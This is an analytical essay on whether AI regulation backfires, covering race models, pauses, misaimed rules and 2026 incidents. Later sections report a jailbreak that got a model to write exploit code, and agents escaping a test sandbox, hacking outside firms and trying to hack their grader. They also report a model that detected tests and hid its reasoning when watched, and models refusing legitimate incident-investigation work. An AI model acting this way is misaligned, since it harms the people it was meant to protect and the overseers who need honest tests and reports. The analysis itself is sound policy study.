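A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on "enmity", which runs from 0, when it doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. By cutting safety a little, a team improves its chance of winning but puts at risk the victories it would have had anyway. In equilibrium each team cuts until these effects balance. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, this happens where safety equals the maximum capability divided by enmity times the number of teams. (If that comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions.)

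With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front, whereas one with a large lead can be more careful. Less enmity makes the race much safer. Halving it reduces the 60% in the table to 20%.

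Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, the winner is probably a strong team that didn't need to take risks, and extra teams make this more likely. At a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 4.7% with two teams to about 4.0% with five.

The model supports part of Belrose's case, since a safety rule that binds only one team lowers that team's score and can let a reckless team win. But if a rule made every team take full precautions, the most capable team would win and there would be no disaster. The model also conflicts with the worry about concentration, because its risk of disaster is usually lower with fewer teams. And it suggests that making companies publish their capabilities could be harmful, though it doesn't cover cases where companies can check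 each other's safety.

A more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. In the model, without a common limit on the computing power used for capability research, they move from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With the limit, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory follows the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

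Belrose expects outsiders to speed up when others stop, but in Gan's baseline they slow down a little. Gan warns that the response depends on how the prize is shared. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements, not measurements, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The comparison between one laboratory's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the percentages. It is also relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

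### When a rule helps and when it costs too much

In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues treat unsafe development as a gamble that is sometimes worth taking. Developers race over many rounds for a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance at normal speed, while unsafe ones advance faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers copy the strategies that succeed, so those strategies spread.

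If unsafe developers go 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, the result depends on the risk of a setback.

| Risk of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What they do without a rule | Effect of requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Loses benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helps |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Little or none |

In a simple example, unsafe developers run a 50% risk of losing everything but reach the prize 1.5 times as fast, which is counted as making it worth 1.5 times as much. The example ignores the small costs and earnings along the way. Two safe developers can each expect half the prize, or 0.5, while two unsafe ones can each expect 0.375 because of the risk. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one can expect 0.75, so each is tempted to cut corners. If the risk is 20%, two unsafe developers can each expect 0.6, and a rule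 that made both of them safe would leave both worse off.

With more teams, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, so a rule helps over a wider range. If the prize is far away, developers earn most of their money along the way and can be more cautious than is good for them. In some of those cases, encouraging risk is the better policy under the model.

"Best" here means the highest average gain for the developers. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk, while other versions spread the damage among the competing developers. If a setback also hurt the public, safety would become worth requiring at some risk below 33%. The model supports the claim that a rule can do more harm than it prevents, but it is hard to know which zone a real race is in.

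In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They put 338 participants into pairs and had them choose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one that was 50% longer. Unsafe steps paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for the winner, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that participants' general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

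In a later search through the data, they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe step after their opponent had done so. This held in every version of the analysis. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions. Companies have boards and lawyers, unlike players in a short game, and may behave differently, but the result gives some support to the idea that one defector makes others less careful.

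### Hardware overhang

Belrose thinks a pause could be dangerous even after it ends. Most proposals would stop the training of larger models but not the development of better chips. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. The same budget would then buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

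This overhang worries her because she considers sudden jumps in capability the main source of catastrophic risk from AI that pursues the wrong goals. When progress is gradual, researchers can test each system, correct it and use it to help control the next. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting them to existing models. She points out that safety researchers had little to experiment on before GPT-3 in 2020, and thinks much of their theoretical work from that time was misguided. A pause starting in 2026 would leave them with much more capable models to study than the GPT-4 she had in mind.

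Her growth rate is close to the long-run trend that Barnett cites, but it measures the price of computing power, not the amount that companies own. That amount can grow much faster because companies also spend more each year. Gan instead assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. If that is roughly right, a sixteenfold increase takes two years rather than ten.

Such growth can't continue through a long pause. Ten years of six-month doublings would multiply computing power about a million times. Even if chips became sixteen times cheaper, a company that now spends $10 billion on them would have to spend more than $600 trillion, several times the world's yearly output. Belrose's figure may therefore be much too low for a short pause, but a price trend is the safer guide for a pause of ten years.

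Algorithms would also improve. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. If researchers kept improving small models at that rate during a two-year pause, a given result would need about a sixth as much computing power. If chips also got cheaper at Belrose's rate over those two years, the result would cost about one-eleventh as much.

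Several things would make the jump smaller. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need some to serve customers. Existing models would improve during the pause, because cheaper computing lets them try more answers and check their work, as Belrose herself points out. Progress could also speed up by less than the increase in computing power. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so sixteen times the computing power would make research four times as fast.

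Without a pause, the same chips would have gone into training earlier, so the overhang compresses the gains in capability into a shorter time rather than adding to them. Whether this is worse depends on what researchers learn during the pause. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by almost two thirds, which makes delay worthwhile despite the extra hardware. But Gan chose that learning rate to match a scenario in which strict safety rules reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, so the model can't show that researchers would learn as much during a real pause.

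### Covering chips, lifting gradually and binding conditionally

A pause could also stop factories from making the most advanced AI chips, so that much less computing power would accumulate. Belrose calls this politically harder, since games, science and many businesses use the same kind of hardware. A ban on only the chips built for large data centres would spare most of these users, but it would still threaten the income of Nvidia and its suppliers, and every country able to make such chips would have to join.

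Governments could also lift a pause in steps. To absorb a sixteenfold overhang, they could double the permitted size of a training run every six months for two years and require tests at each step. Training runs would then grow no faster than Gan assumes they do in ordinary times. Belrose replies that progress would still be faster than if nobody had paused, and that politicians under pressure from rivals abroad are unlikely to follow a careful schedule. The second objection is more serious, because a government that fears it is losing a race has a reason to skip steps.

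The most direct answer to the fear of defection is for each party to promise restraint only as long as the others keep their promises. Suppose the two states in the first table choose again every quarter. If A cheats, it gets 8 instead of 6 each quarter until B notices. After that both race, and A gets 3 instead of 6 every quarter. If A values each quarter at 90% of the one before, it gains from cheating only if it can hide it for at least nine quarters. The agreement can therefore hold without trust if the parties usually detect cheating within two years. Whether they could depends on how well they can verify compliance.

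In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied promises of this kind using their earlier race model. A promise to develop safely takes effect only if both developers make it, and anyone who then breaks it is slowed down as a penalty. Developers who never promised are free to take risks. When the risk was low, this system avoided the losses that come from punishing every unsafe developer. In the middle zone, it made safe behaviour more common than penalties alone did. But if penalties were weak, some developers made the promise and then broke it.

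A conditional promise protects its parties only if they can still catch up after discovering a breach. The calculation with the two states assumes that B can resume the race on equal terms. If a secret head start of a few months gave A a permanent lead, B's threat to resume would not deter A. The same would be true if B had dismissed its researchers or put its data centres to other uses during the pause. A state that doubts it could catch up therefore has a reason to keep its laboratories ready, or not to sign.

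## The view that badly aimed rules reduce safety

A rule can make AI more dangerous even if every developer obeys it and no rival gains from it. This happens when the rule requires the wrong precaution or imposes a useful one on the wrong company. Some people who hold this view are very worried about AI and object to such rules because they want the effort to go into reducing the danger.

### Outdated tests and awkward forms

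*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on an internet forum, makes the case through short pieces of fiction. In the first, Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. A federal agency will not approve the company's new model because it is slightly worse than the old one at recognising people with partly shaved heads, facial tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters and is worried about abilities of the model that nobody has fully explored. But Congress passed the agency's rules before researchers invented an important new technique, and the model has already passed the standard safety checks. Her manager tells her to work only on the face recognition or lose her job.

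In the second story, Barbara and Brian want computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The agency refuses without explanation, although it approves very large requests from leading AI companies and defence contractors. Barbara suspects that officials have known those companies for years, regard them as national assets and wrote the forms with them in mind. She thinks the agency has procedures instead of goals, and she doesn't expect it to pursue its founding purpose, because the coalition that created it had incompatible goals.

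Two more stories in the essay concern rivals abroad and the power of the largest companies, which are the worries of Belrose and Howard.

The stories are illustrations rather than findings. The writer calls them "archetypes meant to illustrate patterns more than they are predictions" and admits that some of them are incompatible, but strongly expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes. The essay supports this with brief comparisons to real institutions, such as the ethics boards that review research on human subjects and American environmental law, which has exemptions to speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable energy.

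Alice's story describes a side effect only if she would have done something more useful without the law. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers and a new law creates work for four. If the company hires four more people, its research continues as before. If it reassigns four of its researchers instead, it loses 40% of its research effort, and the harm depends on what those four would have found. Alice and a colleague had already spent three months between them looking for dangerous abilities without finding any, so an impatient manager might have ended the search anyway. A company might also employ fewer safety researchers if no law required their work.

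The first story fits some kinds of law much better than others. An agency that approves models against a fixed list of tests could easily fall behind the technology. But most of the American frontier bills require a developer to publish its own safety plan and report incidents, and a developer can revise its plan as soon as a new technique appears. Audits are in between, since an auditor may work from a standard checklist that also goes out of date. The second story depends on an agency that rations computing power, which none of those bills would create.

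### A safety floor that lowers safety

A rule can also reduce safety by placing a duty on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, prove this for a simple model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and an adapter turns it into a product, such as a chatbot for a clinic. The developer first chooses how much safety to supply, and the adapter can then add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

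Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 4, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If the developer supplies *d* and the adapter adds *a*, their profits are:

- Developer: 2(*d* + *a*) − *d*²
- Adapter: 2(*d* + *a*) − *a*²

Without a rule, the adapter gains 2 from each extra unit of safety. Adding slightly more costs it 2*a* per unit, so it stops at *a* = 1, however much the developer has supplied. The developer faces the same calculation and supplies 1. The final product has a safety of 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

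Now a regulator bars the adapter from selling any product with a safety level below 1.6. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule allows the developer to contribute no safety and leave the adapter to provide all of it. Without the rule, the adapter would add only 1. It must now add 1.6, which costs it 2.56 out of its revenue of 3.2, and it stays in business because a profit of 0.64 is better than none. The developer contributes nothing because it then collects 3.2 at no cost, more than the 3 it earned before. The product's safety therefore falls from 2 to 1.6.

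Before the rule, the developer could also have supplied nothing, but the adapter would then have added only 1, and the developer would have earned 2. The floor makes supplying nothing profitable because it guarantees that the adapter will do much of the missing work.

A second rule requiring the developer to supply at least 1 unit of safety solves the problem. The adapter then adds 1, as it did originally, and total safety returns to 2. Higher minimums for both companies can produce better results than having no rule.

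| Rule | Developer supplies | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Adapter must reach 1.6, developer 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Adapter must reach 4, developer 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each would like the other to invest more in safety, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so, because half the revenue from each company's effort goes to the other. A law that binds both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. Such a company may not be trying to burden its rivals.

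With these numbers, only floors between 1.5 and 2 on the adapter reduce safety. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, so nothing changes. Above 2, the product has to be safer than it was without the rule, unless the floor is so high that the companies give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. If the developer received only a quarter of the revenue, the range would shrink to between 1.75 and 2.

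The result counts against Howard, who wanted to regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone, because the rule that backfires is a weak one for users and adapters. It supports regulating developers as well, or setting a stricter minimum standard, not the idea that less regulation is always safer.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats safety as a single number that everyone can measure, and it assumes that nobody breaks the law. It also assumes that the adapter can always make up for what the developer neglected, which may be realistic for rude answers but not for an AI system that can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The model includes only one developer, but if there were others, an adapter whose profit had fallen from 3 to 0.64 would have a strong reason to look for a supplier with a safer system, and the fear of losing that customer might stop the developer from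 neglecting safety. The model counts harm to the public only if it reduces what customers pay.

The result does not depend on all of these assumptions. The example fixes an equal split, but in the paper safety can also fall when the companies bargain over the split after learning of the rule, or when they choose how capable to make the product as well as how safe. In a variant with three adapters, a floor of 1.2 on the adapters lowers the safety of two of the three products. These findings all come from mathematics and simulation, however, with no data on how real developers respond to rules for their customers.

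A regulator might not notice that its rule had backfired. In the example, it would find that every product met the standard of 1.6. It could discover that safety had fallen only if it had measured it before the rule took effect.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When a government cuts off all access to a model, it stops harmless and useful work along with the misuse. In 2023, for example, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data.

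Many people in Italy looked for a way around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compares internet use in Italy with an estimate of what it would have been without the ban. Google searches rose for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. More people also used bridges, the less visible entry points to the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. Bridge use jumped on the first working day after the ban and stayed high, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points increased only slightly. *Beyond Code* (2025) also reports a large rise in VPN searches, which returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

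The ban had mixed effects on programmers' work. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced programmers at first produced more and better work without ChatGPT, though this effect shrank over the following days. The ban also affected the routine work of closing reported issues, and output fell when the researchers measured it by project instead of by person. These results count against the simple explanation that ChatGPT had been distracting the less experienced programmers.

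These estimates probably understate the effect of a complete loss of access. If a third of programmers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN and the other two-thirds each lost 9% of their output, the average loss would be only 6%. The researchers could not see which programmers had evaded the ban. They point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so evasion may have been mostly limited to private devices and home connections.

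The ban did not protect the privacy of people who evaded it, since a user with a VPN could give OpenAI the same personal data as before. It failed to prevent a harm, but it would have made those users less safe only if getting around it exposed them to something worse, such as a free VPN service that sold records of their browsing.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American export controls of June 2026 are a better test of the view, because they took a tool away from people who were using it to defend computer systems. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

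Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak, senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and Amodei refused because he considered the jailbreak too narrow to justify it.

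On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

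The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. He thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for the order, but he wrote before the letter became public.

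Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which appeared after Bloomberg had published the letter, is more doubtful. The letter cited two provisions:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 deals with military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order covered foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military use it was meant to prevent.
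- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It does not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model.

The second problem matters more for future rules. Fable 5's users send prompts and get replies but never receive the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on a very large number of replies, a technique known as distillation. According to the essay, this answer is weak because the regulations don't treat the possibility of extracting a technology as an export of it.

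The controls lasted 18 days. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the department let about 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Lau and colleagues report that, in its letter, the department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

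### Did the controls make anyone less safe?

Whether the controls were badly aimed depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

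If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have done the same work with another model the same day. The partners who used Mythos 5 for defence could not replace it so easily, because by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding vulnerabilities. The order would then have hindered defenders more than attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the evidence comes largely from its own tests. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found the company's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

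Others thought defenders had suffered. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions that losing access had stunted the cyber capabilities of some allies abroad, and the think tank CEPA argues that a measure against attackers hurt defenders instead. The size of this harm is hard to establish because it would consist of vulnerabilities that defenders found a few weeks late or that attackers found first, and nobody can list the ones Mythos 5 would have revealed in the meantime.

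The order also had a benefit. To get it lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the jailbreak was as trivial as Anthropic believes, its engineers spent two weeks on a minor problem because the government demanded it, which would be a real example of what happens in Alice's story, but if Sacks is right, this was the work they should have been doing.

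Rozenshtein suggests that the order could also have defeated its own purpose by barring foreign nationals from the model, because some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards may have been among them. He adds that, in the long run, a control of this kind would make it very difficult for American AI companies to attract the foreign talent they depend on.

Programmers seem to have lost little from the suspension of Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and compared them with 8,908 who used Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension, but the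 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 4.3 points, so the true effect may be zero.

The developers did not slow down either. Each opened about 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after Fable 5 returned. Most had gone back to Opus 4.8, which accounted for about three-quarters of their Claude-labelled work during the suspension. After Fable 5 returned, only about 27% of their Claude-labelled work used it.

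Hua's measure could easily miss a real difference. Projects accepted about 93% of these developers' changes before Fable 5 existed, which left little room for improvement, and authors had approved 95% of the merges themselves in a sample of the study's pull requests. The users had also had the model for only three days, too little time to come to depend on it. The results are good evidence that public coding projects continued much as usual, but they provide little evidence about the security specialists who lost Mythos 5, or about firms such as Legion LegalTech, which sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access.

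A longer cut-off might do more damage by sending customers elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop substitutes, even inferior ones. If those substitutes had weaker safeguards, the controls would have moved users to less safe models. Hua's figures can't be used to test this, because they identify models only in work that carries a Claude label.

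### Hugging Face's investigation

A few weeks after the controls ended, defenders again lost the use of leading models, this time without a government order. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, was investigating an attack on its systems. The attacker was a group of AI agents, and investigators had more than 17,000 of its actions to analyse, according to SC Media.

Hugging Face first tried closed models for its investigation. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from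 the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company.

Anthropic's own safeguards, rather than a law, blocked Hugging Face's requests, so the case is not strictly a side effect of regulation. It still shows how a badly aimed precaution can fail, whoever imposes it. The people trying to understand the attack had to follow a usage policy, while the attacking agents did not. A law that made developers liable for misuse could make such refusals more common.

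The June controls may already have had a small effect of this kind, since Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards to satisfy the government and accepted more false alarms. But this evidence does not justify blaming the government for Hugging Face's difficulty, because Anthropic had already made the safeguards broad when it first released Fable 5, knowing that they would block many harmless requests.

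The investigation also depended on a model that some American politicians would like to ban. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, uses the case to argue, like Howard, that governments should regulate conduct. They could, for instance, prosecute fraud and theft of trade secrets without forbidding companies to run a published model. The case partly supports him, because a ban on Chinese open-weight models would have removed the tool that worked. But a closed model with a special route for verified investigators might have served as well, if Hugging Face had been willing to send it the data, so the case does not show that the company needed a Chinese or open-weight model. Hugging Face itself concluded that, before an attack happens, defenders should choose and check a model they can run themselves.

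### Can governments correct the aim?

Some misdirection is unavoidable because officials can only require what they can describe and check, and the most serious danger from a new model may be one that nobody has described yet. The forum essay goes further and predicts that regulations will almost certainly be misdirected, because there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists. It also expresses doubt that agencies correct themselves once their procedures are in place.

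The June controls support only part of this pessimism. They were arguably badly aimed, but the government dropped them within three weeks. And they went wrong because the Commerce Department acted so fast that it skipped the usual checks, whereas the tests in Alice's story were outdated because Congress was too slow. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required.

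Relying on such a quick reversal in future would also be risky. Anthropic could assign engineers to the government's complaint for two weeks, and members of Congress and the press took up its case. A start-up with one product might have run out of money first. The letter was also meant to be private, and outsiders could not examine its legal reasoning until Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the department to explain publicly what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. With that information, other developers could have fixed any real danger, and critics could have challenged the department's claim if it was unfounded.

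Better standards would help officials decide when to act. Anthropic is drafting one for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each discovery on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first score rightly compares what an attacker can do with the jailbreak to what the same attacker could do without it. On Anthropic's account, the June discovery would have scored very low. But the companies drafting the standard make the products it would be used to judge, so a government that adopted it would need its own people to do the scoring.

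The remedies could also be more precise. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, observes that the United States has no standard process for assessing these risks and no proportionate responses to them. An official with more options might have given Anthropic a week to block the reported technique while the model stayed online, and kept a shutdown in reserve. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure into law, as Anthropic's draft bill would.

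Regular reviews could catch rules that have gone out of date. If tests become obsolete after a year and Congress revisits them every three years, they are obsolete two-thirds of the time. An agency that could revise them every year would do much better, though each revision takes up staff time and gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. Reviews also have to measure safety as well as compliance. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an agency that checked only for compliance would renew the floor of 1.6 indefinitely, whereas one that had measured safety before the floor took effect would see that safety had fallen from 2.

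An expiry date goes further, since the rule ends unless legislators renew it. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act sets one only for its block on state laws about developing AI models, which would last three years. However, a legislature may fail to renew a rule for reasons unrelated to its merits. Section 702, an American surveillance law, lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had repeatedly deadlocked over renewing it. Intelligence agencies were still likely to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under certifications they already held. A similar grace period in an AI law would give legislators time to replace an outdated test before it stopped applying.

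## The view that the costs are worth paying

Many people who want strict rules for AI accept that the rules will do some damage, but think AI is dangerous enough to justify it. Their case grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two of its models, one of them an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep models away from outside systems. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face and a client of the technology firm Modal. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

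More than 1,000 agents took part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Early accounts had described a single agent. One message read: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agents also tried to hack the program grading their test.

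The July attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, as Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote this in September 2026, so it is too early to check. The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate an attack nobody requested, but weak evidence about how soon they could do so on that scale.

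Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. What it called a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Sanders's office says Meta has also acknowledged that its AI escaped human control and hacked another company.

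These incidents alone do not justify a pause. Checking the connection before each test could have prevented Anthropic's July break-ins, and a law requiring such checks would have almost no side effects. People who want stricter rules must also argue that models are improving faster than companies are learning to contain them. Amodei believes this, because AI now helps build its successors and has advanced much faster since about the summer.

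Safety tests may also be getting less reliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes how outside testers examined Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Astra detected that it was being tested around half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These findings make good behaviour in a test less reassuring, though they don't show that Astra is dangerous.

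### Repealing a rule and undoing a catastrophe

Supporters of regulation argue that it is better to restrict AI first and relax the rules later. Legislators can repeal the restrictions if the danger turns out to be small, and society will have lost a few years of benefits. But if the government does nothing and AI kills most people or permanently takes power from them, the harm can't be undone.

Suppose a rule does 1 point of harm a year, and it takes three years to learn whether AI is dangerous. A catastrophe would do 1,000 points of harm, and its chance is 1% without the rule and zero with it. Over the three years, the rule does 3 points of harm and prevents an expected 10, so it is worth having even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

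But this holds only if legislators repeal the rule when they no longer need it. If a permanent rule would lose 100 points, the rule stops being worthwhile once the chance that they never repeal it exceeds about 7%. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that open-ended restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. That delay need not be permanent, but on these numbers even a ten-year rule loses 10 points, as many as it saves.

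Some people think a permanent rule could be far worse than that. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calls the global tyranny that a pause might require "itself an existential risk". If it counted for the same 1,000 points as the AI catastrophe, a 0.7% chance of it would be enough to make the rule's expected harm greater than its expected benefit. She also thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want a moratorium, because governments don't pause most new technologies.

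Advocates of a halt reply that states already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without creating a world tyranny, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. The comparison would be poor if training became as cheap as Barnett expects.

Concentrated power could be irreversible too. If Howard is right that a few groups with full access to the most powerful AI could become stronger than any state, legislators might be unable to take that access away. This is a strong objection to a rule that gives a few companies exclusive access, but a very weak one to a requirement to report break-ins. The same companies could also gain such power without any rule, by developing the most powerful AI first.

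Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and repealing a rule later would come too late for patients like him. Supporters of the irreversibility argument must therefore mean only harm that destroys a society's ability to correct its mistakes. Loss of self-government is such a harm, while slow approval of medicines is not, because the country can still change its policy.

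Governments that do nothing now may also regulate later in a hurry, with worse rules than they could write today. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the think tank Institute for Progress, fear that a backlash against AI will lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also expects governments to try to slow AI sooner or later, and to choose a flawed method unless someone has worked out a better one.

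### A halt

Some people want to stop the development of more powerful AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

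Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for both a pause and a ban and wrote that they couldn't wait until 2027, according to VOA. President Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

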